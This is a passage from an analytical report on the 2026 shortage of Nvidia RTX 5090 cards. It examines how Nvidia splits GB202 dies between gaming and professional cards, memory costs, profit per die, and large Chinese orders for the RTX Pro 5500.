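The rival explanation, that AI companies were buying up gaming cards, became popular in mid-September. 3DM's *AI企业被曝批量采购RTX 5090组建服务器 部分零售报价突破5000美元* (2026), based on an article from the hardware site TechPowerUp, describes photos of several pallets of new RTX 5090s in retail boxes at a site where workers were unpacking them for AI servers. The buyers had reportedly chosen these cards over the RTX Pro 6000. 3DM compares the purchases to the cryptocurrency boom, when miners bought GeForce cards in bulk.

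*RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000* (Amir, 2026) warned three days later that the photos might be AI-generated. It also noted that Nvidia's driver licence has prohibited this kind of use since 2017, though that would not physically stop anyone. Even if the photos are genuine, they show hundreds of cards at only one site. The Russian site iXBT.com noted that one can only guess how many cards are sold this way.

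There is better evidence that some people use RTX 5090s for AI. When the average card cost nearly $4,000, a Vietnamese shop built a customer an AI server with seven of them and 224GB of graphics memory in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seven RTX 5090 GPUs power AI server worth over $30,000*. Tom's Hardware also reported that an American retailer had sold an RTX 5090 with a blower cooler for $5,999. The blower's fan pushes hot air out of the back of the card, so several cards can sit close together in a server. The card's maker, AFOX, does not appear to be an official Nvidia partner.

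Workshops in China go further and rebuild ordinary gaming cards. They remove the die and memory chips from an RTX 5090 and solder them to a new circuit board with a blower cooler. Khan described this in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI*, well before the October shortage.

A leaked video brought the practice back into the news in late October. Tangermann (2026) suggested in *Leaked Video Shows Chinese Factory Taking Apart Thousands of RTX 5090s* that such workshops might be one reason for the high prices and poor availability. Stripped cards may also be turning up outside China. In early September, Schilling reported in *Nun auch in Deutschland* that a German buyer had received an RTX 5090 with no graphics chip or memory, though a single case like this could also be ordinary fraud.

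The scale of the conversions is very uncertain. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarises a Tom's Hardware estimate of thousands of conversions a day, and cautions that the figure rests on leaked footage. Even 2,000 a day would be about 60,000 cards a month. If the workshops were getting that many in October, either Nvidia's partners were still delivering RTX 5090s in large numbers or somebody had built up an enormous stock. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, in the same summary, that Nvidia had halted production, and the simplest explanation is that the estimate is too high.

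Demand from AI buyers may well explain a good part of the price rise up to September, when there was little sign that board partners were losing their kits. But it cannot explain why Nvidia would refuse a backorder, or why card makers would plan to buy fewer coolers. If Hartung's contacts are right, supply to some partners had fallen by late October, regardless of demand.

Heavy buying by AI companies is also consistent with a shift to RTX Pro. If these companies will pay several times the list price for a gaming card with a GB202 chip, Nvidia has good reason to expect them to buy more professional cards with the same chip.

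## Which cards use GB202, and whether they compete for the same dies

Gaming and professional cards compete for the same GB202 dies, and the competition became more direct about four weeks before the leak. On 14 September 2026 Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 5500, the first professional card with the same number of active SMs as the RTX 5090. Nearly any die good enough for the gaming card can now go into this professional card instead. Previously, if such a die fell short of the RTX Pro 6000, Nvidia had to switch off more of its SMs to use it in a professional card.

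### The cards built on GB202

CUDA cores, in the table below, are Nvidia's name for the small arithmetic units in each SM.

| Card | Active SMs | CUDA cores | Memory | Bus width | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Maximum power | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 170 | 21,760 | 32GB | 512-bit | 1,792 | 575W | 30 January 2025 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 D | 170 | 21,760 | 32GB | 512-bit | 1,792 | 575W | January 2025 |
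| GeForce RTX 5090 D V2 | 170 | 21,760 | 24GB | 384-bit | 1,344 | 575W | August 2025 |
| RTX Pro 6000 Workstation | 188 | 24,064 | 96GB | 512-bit | 1,792 | 600W | April 2025 |
| RTX Pro 6000 Max-Q Workstation | 188 | 24,064 | 96GB | 512-bit | 1,792 | 300W | April 2025 |
| RTX Pro 6000 Server | 188 | 24,064 | 96GB | 512-bit | 1,597 | 600W | later in 2025 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 156 | 19,968 | 84GB | 448-bit (inferred) | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | 2025 |
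| RTX Pro 5500 | 170 | 21,760 | 84GB | 448-bit (inferred) | 1,398 | 600W | 14 September 2026 |
| RTX Pro 5000 | 110 | 14,080 | 48GB or 72GB | 384-bit | 1,344 | 300W | 2025 |

Each SM has 128 CUDA cores, so readers can check a card's reported SM count by dividing its core count by 128. Nvidia (2026) lists 14,080 cores in its data sheet for the RTX Pro 5000, or 110 SMs. PNY (2025), which sells Nvidia's professional cards, lists 24,064 cores for the RTX Pro 6000, or 188 SMs.

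Nvidia's architecture paper describes the RTX Pro 6000 as using "the full GB202 GPU", which would mean 192 SMs. But the same paper lists 752 texture units for the card, which at four per SM again gives 188 SMs.

The table's row for the RTX Pro 6000D, which is sold only in China, is the least certain. Its figure of 156 SMs comes from a Tom's Hardware comparison that TechRadar repeated, and its core count is that figure multiplied by 128.

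Nvidia's data sheet lists the same number of cores for both memory sizes of the RTX Pro 5000, so the 72GB version needs more memory but not a better die, even though Nvidia advertised it with slightly more AI performance than the data sheet gives (2,142 trillion operations a second against 2,064). The RTX Pro 4500 and the cards below it use smaller dies, so they don't compete with the RTX 5090 for GB202.

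The RTX 5090 was the only card using GB202 for its first weeks on sale. It was due in shops on 30 January 2025, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs*. Nvidia (2025) announced the first professional cards of this generation on 18 March. The two RTX Pro 6000 workstation cards were due to reach distributors in April, and the RTX Pro 5000 and the server card were due later that year, according to CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils Blackwell RTX PRO GPUs with up to 96GB VRAM*. The 72GB RTX Pro 5000 came in December, according to Milburn (2025), in *Desktop GPUs adapt to growing AI workloads*.

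### Four cards with 170 SMs

TechRadar noted that, of the GB202 cards Tom's Hardware compared, only the RTX 5090 and the RTX Pro 5500 have 170 active SMs. This isn't true of all GB202 cards, because the RTX 5090 D and D V2 also have 21,760 CUDA cores, and therefore 170 SMs. Nvidia limited the D's AI speed and cut the D V2's memory to meet US export rules, but it didn't reduce the SM count of either card.

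The correction changes little about TechRadar's main point. Both D cards are GeForce cards, so the RTX Pro 5500 is still the first professional card with exactly 170 active SMs. For more than nineteen months, every card with that number was a gaming card.

The factory notice that hongxing2020 shared also covered the D cards. If the notice is right, all three gaming uses of the 170-SM grade would end together, leaving the RTX Pro 5500 as the only card that uses it.

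### How the RTX Pro 5500 gets 84GB and 1,398 gigabytes a second

GB202 has sixteen memory controllers, which connect the die to its memory chips (modules) over 32 data lines each. A controller can serve one module, or two if the card has modules on both sides of its circuit board. The RTX 5090 has one 2GB module per controller, for a total of 32GB. The RTX Pro 6000 has two 3GB modules per controller, sixteen on each side of the board, for a total of 96GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell RTX Pro with up to 96GB of VRAM*.

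The RTX Pro 5500 has 28 modules of 3GB, again on both sides of the board, according to TechRadar. That makes 84GB. With two modules per 32-bit controller, the card needs fourteen controllers, which gives it a 448-bit bus.

The card's bandwidth is 1,398 gigabytes a second, or about 24.96 gigabits a second for each line of its memory bus (448 × 24.96 ÷ 8 = 1,398). The total is 22 per cent less than the RTX 5090's 1,792 gigabytes a second, because the bus is an eighth narrower and each line runs about 11 per cent slower. The RTX Pro 6000 workstation card runs the same kind of memory, in 3GB modules, at 28 gigabits a second, so the lower speed is probably deliberate, and export rules are the likely reason.

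Nvidia publishes the 1,398 figure but apparently not the bus width, and sources disagree about the width. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) and PNY both give 416 bits. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, suspected that PNY had made a typo and suggested 448 bits instead.

The arithmetic supports Lilly's figure of 448 bits. A 416-bit bus would use thirteen controllers and 26 modules, and to reach 84GB with 3GB and 4GB modules, it would have to mix twenty 3GB modules with six 4GB ones. Each line would also have to run at about 26.9 gigabits a second, which no other card in the table does. A 448-bit bus needs only identical modules, and its line speed matches that of another Nvidia card. Nvidia's data sheet *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* gives a bandwidth of 1,597 gigabytes a second,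 or 24.95 gigabits a second on each of 512 lines. The 6000D also has 84GB, so its bus is probably 448 bits wide too.

The RTX 5090 runs small AI models faster, but the RTX Pro 5500 can hold larger ones. If a language model has to read 24GB of parameters to generate each word, memory bandwidth limits the RTX 5090 to about 75 words a second and the RTX Pro 5500 to about 58. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70GB, which is too large for the RTX 5090. The RTX Pro 5500 could hold it and generate at most 20 words a second.

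### Why the RTX Pro 5500 is not a relabelled RTX 5090

Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 5500 on a product page, and Lilly knew of no press release. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* described the new card as an RTX 5090 with more memory. That is about right for computing power, but the rest of the card differs quite a lot.

Its memory has error correction (ECC). Memory chips occasionally flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, and ECC stores extra check bits that let the hardware detect and repair most of these errors. A flipped bit in a game might colour one pixel wrongly for a sixtieth of a second, but in an engineering simulation that runs for days, it could spoil the result without anyone noticing.

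An owner can also split the card into two isolated instances of up to 42GB, each with its own memory, cache and cores, according to 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026). Each instance has more memory than a whole RTX 5090. The RTX Pro 6000 can be split into four instances.

RTX Pro cards also come with professional drivers and certifications from software makers. Nvidia promises their buyers "long lifecycle availability". That gives Nvidia a reason to protect the supply of professional cards when dies are scarce, though it doesn't show that Nvidia has done so.

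The card is meant for rack-mounted workstations and comes with air or liquid cooling. Nvidia rates it at up to 600W, compared with 575W for the RTX 5090.

Some of these differences depend on software and on which features Nvidia enables, but the memory difference is physical. A new label and a different driver can't turn a finished RTX 5090 into an RTX Pro 5500, because the gaming card has sixteen 2GB modules on a board with no room for 28. Chinese workshops that convert gaming cards for AI servers have to move the die to a new board for much the same reason.

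The two products therefore compete for bare dies, not finished cards. Nvidia has to choose between them before it sells a die to a board partner as part of a kit. RTX 5090s already in warehouses will remain gaming cards, and any kits that board partners already hold will most likely become gaming cards too.

### Which dies can go into which card

A die can be used in a card only if it meets all of the card's requirements. The best known is the number of working SMs, and the next table adds the number of working memory controllers. The table assumes that everything else on the die works and that the 6000D uses fourteen controllers.

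| Working parts of the die | RTX Pro 6000 | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 D V2 | RTX Pro 5500 | RTX Pro 6000D | RTX Pro 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 SMs, 16 controllers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 190 SMs, 15 controllers | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 175 SMs, 16 controllers | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 160 SMs, 16 controllers | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 120 SMs, 16 controllers | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

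A GB202 die with 175 working SMs can't be used in an RTX Pro 6000, which needs 188, but Nvidia can switch off five SMs and use it in an RTX 5090. Before September 2026, Nvidia could use such a die in a professional card only by switching off 19 SMs for the China-only 6000D or 65, more than a third of the working SMs, for the RTX Pro 5000. Now it can switch off five, as for the RTX 5090, and sell the die in an RTX Pro 5500.

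The RTX Pro 5500 needs only fourteen working memory controllers, so it can use some dies that could never have become a standard RTX 5090. Using those dies doesn't reduce the supply of RTX 5090s for gamers outside China. TechRadar's conclusion that the RTX Pro 5500 draws on exactly the dies that used to go mainly into the RTX 5090 therefore slightly overstates the overlap.

A few dies should also fit only the RTX 5090, because it has two video decoders, the circuits that unpack compressed video, while the RTX Pro 5500 has three. Decoders are small, so defects should rarely leave a die with only two working ones. Nvidia hasn't published its requirements for clock speed and power draw, which could also limit some dies to one of the two cards.

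### Whether Nvidia needed the new card to move dies

The RTX Pro 5500 may not be essential to a large shift, despite the example of the 175-SM die, because dies like that could be fairly uncommon.

At the illustrative rate of one defect per ten square centimetres, a GB202 die has 0.75 defects on average. Nvidia builds its SMs in pairs, and every SM count in the first table is even, which is consistent with switching them off in pairs too. The RTX Pro 6000 uses 94 of the die's 96 pairs, so two can be defective. If every defect spoiled one pair and nothing else, any die with up to two defects could be used in that card. The chance of two or fewer defects is e^(−0.75) × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75²/2), or about 96 per cent. At twice the defect rate, it would be 81 per cent.

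The real share must be lower, because some defects hit parts that many SMs share, and the RTX Pro 6000 also needs all 128 megabytes of the die's cache. A defect in a cluster's common circuitry could disable all sixteen of its SMs, leaving at most 176. That is too few for an RTX Pro 6000 but enough for an RTX 5090, which has only eleven of its twelve clusters active. Dies with 170 to 176 working SMs probably result more often from a failed cluster than from eight or more separate defects. Other dies may have enough working SMs but run too slowly or draw too much power.

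Even with those allowances, the model suggests that many RTX 5090s contain dies that Nvidia could have sold in an RTX Pro 6000. The gaming and professional lines have been competing for those dies since spring 2025, and Nvidia could have shifted them to professional cards without launching a new product.

Unless Nvidia sells very few RTX Pro 5000s, it is probably also making some of them from dies that could have gone into an RTX 5090, because few dies should be so badly damaged that only 110 to 155 of their SMs work. It might do this to offer professionals a cheaper card that draws only 300W.

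Nvidia could always have sent nearly all its usable GB202 dies to the professional line, as MEGAsizeGPU claimed it would, but it would have wasted many working SMs on dies with fewer than 188. The main effect of the RTX Pro 5500 was therefore to let Nvidia do so with little waste. That makes the leaker's claim more plausible than it would have been a year earlier, but being able to make the shift is weak evidence that Nvidia decided to.

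The launch of the RTX Pro 5500 also doesn't clearly show which dies Nvidia had in stock. Nvidia may have chosen 170 SMs because it had many dies of that grade and wanted to sell them to professionals. Or it may have wanted a model below the RTX Pro 6000, or one it could export, and chosen a configuration it already tested for and knew how to produce in volume. In that case, many RTX Pro 5500s would contain dies good enough for the RTX Pro 6000, and the new card would be taking dies from both the RTX Pro 6000 and the RTX 5090.

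The timing also leaves it unclear whether the RTX Pro 5500 contributed to the RTX 5090 shortage. RTX 5090s were already selling for two and a half times their list price at the start of September, before the RTX Pro 5500 appeared. But Nvidia would have needed to set dies aside for the new card before its release, which could have reduced the supply of RTX 5090s by then. Nvidia hasn't said when production began.

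## What a GB202 die earns in each card

Nvidia makes far more money from a GB202 die in an RTX Pro 5500 than in an RTX 5090. At October 2026 prices, this would be true even if Nvidia received the full price shoppers paid for the RTX 5090. The comparison is closer if Nvidia is short of memory rather than dies, because the RTX 5090 needs much less memory. Which card earns more for the memory it uses then depends on how much of the RTX 5090's street price reaches Nvidia.

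### What the cards sell for

According to TechRadar, Chinese technology companies reportedly ordered the RTX Pro 5500 in bulk at about $11,400 each, 5.7 times the RTX 5090's list price of $1,999. TechRadar also reports that a US reseller, SHI Government Solutions, listed the card at $17,999, nine times the RTX 5090's list price.

The $17,999 figure is less reliable because it is higher than the latest reported price of the RTX Pro 6000, which has more memory and more active SMs. Either the RTX Pro 6000's price has risen again since that report, or SHI's listing is well above what most buyers pay.

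The RTX Pro 6000's price has nearly doubled since 2025, when Tom's Hardware found the card at a US retailer for $8,565. By June 2026 it cost $13,250, according to Liu's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250* (2026). Nvidia raised the price to $16,000 in August, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000* and Schilling's *Nun 16.000 USD*.

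Prices for the RTX Pro 5000 are older. The 48GB version cost $4,569 at the same retailer in 2025. Nvidia announced no recommended price for the 72GB version, but that December SHI listed it at $9,999 and the British shop Scan listed it at the equivalent of $9,310, according to CG Channel's *NVIDIA launches 72GB RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell GPU*. BuildCores, a price-tracking site, lists it from $9,209.99 on an undated page, *NVIDIA RTX PRO™ 5000 72GB Blackwell GDDR7*.

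At 2025 prices, an RTX Pro 6000 already cost 4.3 times as much as an RTX 5090, yet Nvidia kept making the gaming card, presumably because it had too few professional orders to use up its dies. The higher price per die gives Nvidia a reason to move dies to professional cards only if enough customers will buy those cards.

### The cost of the die and the memory

A professional card also costs more to make. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes the price of a 4N wafer or the yield of GB202, so any estimate of the die's cost depends on assumptions. If a wafer costs $15,000 to $30,000 and 50 to 65 of its roughly 70 dies are good enough for some card, each usable die costs about $230 to $600. Khullar (2026), in *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump*, partly blamed higher TSMC wafer prices for a jump in South Korean card prices, but a 20 per cent rise in wafer prices would add at most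 $120 to each die's cost.

Memory prices are a little better documented. In July 2026, a 2GB GDDR7 chip cost $20 and a 3GB chip $60 to $70, according to *NVIDIA Hikes Graphics Card Prices For The Third Time This Year* (Saleem, 2026). The market-research firm TrendForce attributes the same figures to sources of the hardware site VideoCardz, so they probably come from a single report.

At those prices, the sixteen 2GB chips in an RTX 5090 cost $320, and the twenty-eight 3GB chips in an RTX Pro 5500 cost $1,680 to $1,960. The professional card's memory would cost roughly three to eight times as much as its die. This is consistent with *Memory chips are now more expensive than compute chips* (Shilov, 2026), which reported in September that memory had become more expensive than processors per unit of area.

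The table's last column shows the money left after paying for memory. That money still has to cover the die, board, cooler, assembly and support, as well as any share that distributors and shops keep.

| Card and price | Multiple of $1,999 | Memory cost at July 2026 prices | Left after memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at $1,999 (list) | 1.0 | $320 | $1,679 |
| RTX 5090 at $8,045 (Best Buy, 10 October) | 4.0 | $320 | $7,725 |
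| RTX Pro 5000 72GB at $9,210 | 4.6 | $1,440–1,680 | $7,530–7,770 |
| RTX Pro 5500 at $11,400 (Chinese orders) | 5.7 | $1,680–1,960 | $9,440–9,720 |
| RTX Pro 6000 at $16,000 | 8.0 | $1,920–2,240 | $13,760–14,080 |
| RTX Pro 5500 at $17,999 (SHI) | 9.0 | $1,680–1,960 | $16,040–16,320 |

Subtracting the cost of the die widens the relative gap between the two cards' prices. If the die costs $230, an RTX Pro 5500 at $11,400 leaves about six and a half times as much as an RTX 5090 at list price. If the die costs $600, it leaves more than eight times as much.

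The cost of the die doesn't affect the choice between the two cards, however, because Nvidia pays it either way. At $11,400, the RTX Pro 5500 brings in $9,401 more than an RTX 5090 at list price, but its memory costs $1,360 to $1,640 more. That leaves an extra $7,760 to $8,040 per die. The RTX 5090 would be the better choice only if the larger board, professional drivers and customer support used up nearly all of this.

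### How expensive memory would have to be

TechRadar argued that the additional memory doesn't come close to explaining the price gap, and memory prices support this. The RTX Pro 5500 has 52GB more memory than the RTX 5090, and that memory would have to cost about $181 per GB to account for the whole $9,401 difference. In July, 3GB chips cost $20 to $23 per GB.

That calculation slightly favors TechRadar's argument because it counts only the extra 52GB as the more expensive 3GB chips, while the RTX Pro 5500 uses them for all 84GB. If 2GB chips stay at $20, the gap disappears once a 3GB chip costs $347, or about $116 per GB, which is still five to six times the July price.

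Memory has become more expensive since July, but probably not by that much. In early October, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reported a TrendForce forecast that graphics memory prices would keep rising in the fourth quarter and that conventional memory prices would rise by 10 to 15 per cent. A basic laptop memory chip cost $27.50 in October (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). Such chips usually hold 1GB or 2GB, so they cost roughly $14 to $28 per GB.

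Memory doesn't explain most of the RTX Pro 6000's price rises either, although TechSpot attributes them to the "AI-fueled memory crunch". The card's price rose by $7,435, while all 32 of its memory chips would cost at most $2,240 at July prices. Unless Nvidia pays far more than the reported price, memory accounts for at most about 30 per cent of the increase. Much of the rest is probably extra profit for Nvidia or its distributors.

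### How much of the street price reaches Nvidia

When a board partner makes an RTX 5090, Nvidia receives the price of the GPU and VRAM kit, not the retail price. The kit price isn't public. Club386's *Nvidia reportedly raises prices of GPU and VRAM kits* describes the kit as the largest cost of building a card, and the finished card was meant to sell for $1,999, so $1,000 to $1,500 is a reasonable guess for the kit's original price.

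Nvidia reportedly raised kit prices three times between January and July 2026:

- In January they went up by 10 to 15 per cent. HWCooling's *Graphics cards to get more expensive, board partners raise prices* attributed the increase to memory alone, with the price of the graphics chip unchanged.
- In May the RTX 5090 kit went up by $300, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA is reportedly preparing an RTX 5090 price hike*, which relied on the Chinese forum Board Channels.
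- In July kits went up by 20 to 30 per cent, according to Saleem and PC Gamer's *The memory crisis keeps getting worse*. Both cite the same Taiwanese newspaper, Economic Daily News.

Applying these increases to the guess above gives a kit price of roughly $1,700 to $2,600 by August. Nvidia's income from each partner-made RTX 5090 would then be fairly close to the card's original list price and far below $8,000.

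The increases also look too large for memory alone. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China*, wrote in July that graphics memory costs had risen tenfold. If that is right, a 2GB chip reported at $20 that month once cost $2, and the sixteen chips in an RTX 5090 cost $288 more than before. The $300 added in May would have covered that, yet Nvidia reportedly raised prices before and after as well. Either Nvidia pays more than the reported $20 a chip, or it now charges more for the die too.

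None of these price rises dates from October. The closest is a PC maker's warning about future prices, reported that month in TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker*. On 4 November, Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, reported increases of up to about $500 on some versions of the RTX 5090 and attributed them to Nvidia. But the post Leong quotes lists the increases under two card makers, Colorful and Galax, so those companies may be keeping part of the money.

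Even if Nvidia received all $500 on top of the highest kit estimate, it would get about $3,100 from a card that sold for $8,045. The other $4,900 would pay for the board and cooler, with the rest going to partners, distributors and shops. It's unclear who gets most of it. Tom's Hardware's *$4,429 order for a ROG Astral RTX 5090 cancelled by Nvidia* describes a buyer who lost an order for an Asus card because of a sudden $500 price increase, and Asus was blamed for it. Asus may have been taking advantage of the shortage or passing on a higher cost.

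Middlemen also take a share of professional sales. If they kept a fifth of the $11,400, Nvidia would receive $9,120, still about three times the $3,100.

Even if Nvidia raised kit prices enough to capture the RTX 5090's full street price of $8,045, it would have only $7,725 left after memory, compared with at least $9,440 for the RTX Pro 5500. Of the professional cards in the table, only the RTX Pro 5000 would leave Nvidia no more than the RTX 5090 would at that price.

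### If memory is the scarce part

Profit per die is the right measure when Nvidia has plenty of memory and orders but too few dies. If it has plenty of dies but too little memory, the right measure is profit per gigabyte of memory.

At list price, an RTX 5090 sells for $62 per GB of memory ($1,999 ÷ 32). An RTX Pro 5500 at $11,400 sells for $136 per GB, and an RTX Pro 6000 at $16,000 for $167. But an RTX 5090 at $8,045 sells for $251 per GB, more than any of the professional cards, including the RTX Pro 5500 at SHI's price ($214).

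Suppose Nvidia has either 100 dies and unlimited memory, or 8,400GB of memory and unlimited dies:

| Card and price | Sales from 100 dies | Sales from 8,400GB |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at $1,999 | $0.20 million | $0.52 million (262 cards) |
| RTX 5090 at $8,045 | $0.80 million | $2.11 million (262 cards) |
| RTX Pro 5500 at $11,400 | $1.14 million | $1.14 million (100 cards) |

The RTX 5090 earns Nvidia more than the RTX Pro 5500 only if memory is scarce and Nvidia receives a large part of the street price. To match the RTX Pro 5500's $136 per GB, Nvidia would need about $4,340 from each RTX 5090, or 54 per cent of the $8,045 street price. A kit at $1,700 to $2,600 brings in only $53 to $82 per GB, so Nvidia probably earns more per GB from the RTX Pro 5500 too.

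Partners who can sell a card for $8,000 would probably pay $4,500 for the kit, though, and at that price the RTX 5090 would be the better use of scarce memory. If memory were Nvidia's only problem, it would have had good reason to quote partners a much higher price. Instead, at least one partner reportedly couldn't order kits at all. This is a modest sign that Nvidia had a more profitable use for the dies, although it may have had no suitable memory for the kits.

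The RTX 5090 uses 2GB memory chips and the RTX Pro 5500 uses 3GB ones, so a shortage of one size doesn't immediately affect the card that uses the other. Over time, though, memory makers can change what they produce. In September, Uko (2026) reported in *Micron discontinues 2GB GDDR7 chips for gaming GPUs* that Micron was dropping the 2GB chip for the more profitable 3GB one.

Nvidia may have given scarce memory to professional cards before. In November 2025, Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Rumored To Be Delayed* suggested that Nvidia had postponed gaming cards with 3GB memory chips to concentrate on products with higher margins, such as the RTX Pro 6000. That was also a rumour, and Wccftech presented the motive only as a possibility.

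### Why professional buyers pay more

AI buyers pay for memory on a single card. Nvidia promotes the 72GB RTX Pro 5000 for "memory-hungry workflows", and the same argument applies to the RTX Pro 5500. A 70GB AI model fits on one RTX Pro 5500 but needs three RTX 5090s. Together, those three cards can draw 1,725W, compared with 600W for the RTX Pro 5500, and they have to keep exchanging data.

At list price, three RTX 5090s cost $5,997, about half the price of one RTX Pro 5500 at $11,400, so many buyers would accept the inconvenience of using three cards. At $8,045 each, the three cost $24,135, more than twice the price of the professional card. A shortage of RTX 5090s therefore helps sell RTX Pro cards, whether or not Nvidia intended it.

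Engineering firms and studios care more about error correction, certified drivers and long-term availability. For a firm whose engineers cost $100 an hour, the $9,401 difference in price equals 94 hours of work. One or two failed simulations before a deadline could cost that much.

The GeForce driver licence bans data-centre use. A small workshop can ignore the ban without much risk, but a cloud company that advertises its hardware and needs Nvidia's goodwill for its next order can't do so as easily. The ban therefore keeps some of the richest customers away from the cheaper card and lets Nvidia charge them more for the same die, which economists call price discrimination.

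The most important difference may be that an AI card can earn money. Suppose a company rents out an RTX Pro 5500 for $1 an hour and finds customers for 80 per cent of the hours in a year. It takes in $7,008 a year and, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, spends about $420 on electricity for the card. The $11,400 card pays for itself in about 21 months. Each additional $1,000 on the price delays that by less than two months, so the company can accept a large increase if it expects to use the card for four or five years. A gamer has no such income to offset a higher price.

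### Why Nvidia might keep making the RTX 5090

In 羽神翼's report, Fisher credited GeForce with Nvidia's success. GeForce could also help Nvidia's future sales, because students and independent programmers learn CUDA on gaming cards they own, and some later choose hardware for companies that buy thousands of chips. But they can also learn CUDA on much cheaper GeForce cards, and they need an RTX 5090 mainly for models that don't fit in 16GB. The extra memory is a real advantage for AI work, but fewer people need it.

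Keeping the RTX 5090 also helps protect Nvidia in case AI companies stop buying its chips, as cryptocurrency miners did after buying graphics cards in huge numbers. Nvidia would then want gamers to still be in the habit of buying its most expensive card, and board partners to still be able to build it.

The lack of competition from AMD is a weaker reason. In Mujtaba's list of Chinese prices, AMD's most expensive gaming card, the RX 9070 XT, has an official price equivalent to $738, compared with $2,435 for the RTX 5090. A gamer who can't find an RTX 5090 has no AMD card of the same class to switch to and may well buy an RTX 5080 instead. Nvidia would therefore lose few customers to AMD by making fewer RTX 5090s.

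The cost of keeping the card depends on how many Nvidia makes. At a difference of about $8,000 per die, making 10,000 RTX 5090s a month would cost Nvidia around $80 million in lost monthly profit, as long as it could have sold the same number of RTX Pro 5500s. Making 1,000 a month would cost $8 million. That would be enough to keep Nvidia at the top of the gaming benchmarks and the design in production, so the cheapest way to get those two benefits is to make a small number. A small number would not satisfy the argument about programmers, which depends on how many people can buy the card.

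## How many RTX Pro cards buyers want, and why China matters

Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than six million RTX Pro 5500s, at least twice as many as Nvidia could make for the whole world in 2027. Some of these orders are probably inflated, but even if almost 90% of them disappeared, the rest would match what one large buyer expects Nvidia to deliver by the end of 2027. Weak demand is therefore unlikely to stop Nvidia from moving every GB202 die to professional cards. The delivery estimates fit the leak less well, because Chinese buyers expect only tens of thousands of cards before spring 2027.

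### The orders

On 20 October, ten days after the leak, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) described the three companies' orders for the RTX Pro 5500. ByteDance owns TikTok, and Alibaba and Tencent run large cloud businesses. Reuters relied on three anonymous sources, not all of whom confirmed every figure. The last three rows of the table come from Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026), a longer summary of the Reuters report.

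| Claim | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| The three companies ordered more than three million cards, worth over $35 billion | 2 |
| The price is about $11,400 a card | 2 |
| All Chinese orders together exceed six million | 2 |
| Nvidia told customers and partners it could not guarantee to fill the orders | 3 |
| Partners might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested | 1 |
| Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027 | 1 |
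| Buyers will use the cards mainly to run trained AI models | 3 |
| From 2027 Nvidia will give much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin, its next data-centre platform | 2 |
| Chinese hopes of buying more powerful chips have faded | 2 |

The size of the orders is therefore better supported than the size of the supply. The two supply figures come from different people and are hard to reconcile. Between 5 and 10 per cent of six million is 300,000 to 600,000 cards. If Nvidia made three million and sent China only that many, at least 2.4 million would be left for other buyers, which seems far too many for a workstation card. More likely, three million was an upper limit well above Nvidia's actual plans.

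The three buyers did not respond to Reuters, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026). Nvidia blamed "outdated" curbs, according to Stan's headline. Two weeks later, an Nvidia spokesperson gave Bloomberg a fuller answer, complaining about obsolete US export controls and China's limits on American imports, but declined to discuss shipments. Like Fisher's remarks about the RTX 5090, the response included no quantity.

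### What China expects to receive

Bloomberg published its own report on 4 November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* quotes Bloomberg's main finding, that buyers would get "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" of the cards in the next few months. Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026) gives the period as four months, with several thousand cards arriving by the end of 2026 and tens of thousands around February. This is consistent with Stan's account that Nvidia told customers to expect early samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027.

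The 1 per cent figure covers only the start of deliveries. Europa Press also reports an estimate of 700,000 cards by the end of 2027, or about 12 per cent of the orders. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) attributes that number to an internal projection by one of the main buyers, so it is a customer's guess about Nvidia's plans. The 12 per cent share is just above the 5 to 10 per cent that Reuters' source mentioned. If about 60,000 cards arrive by the end of February, reaching 700,000 would require 64,000 a month from March to December.

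The orders probably hardly changed, although Tom's Hardware wrote that they had risen from $35 billion to $70 billion. The $35 billion covered only the three largest buyers. Reuters had already reported that buyers across China had ordered more than six million cards, which would cost about $68 billion at $11,400 each. The two news agencies therefore agree on the total, but they may have spoken to some of the same people.

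### Why Nvidia can sell this card in China

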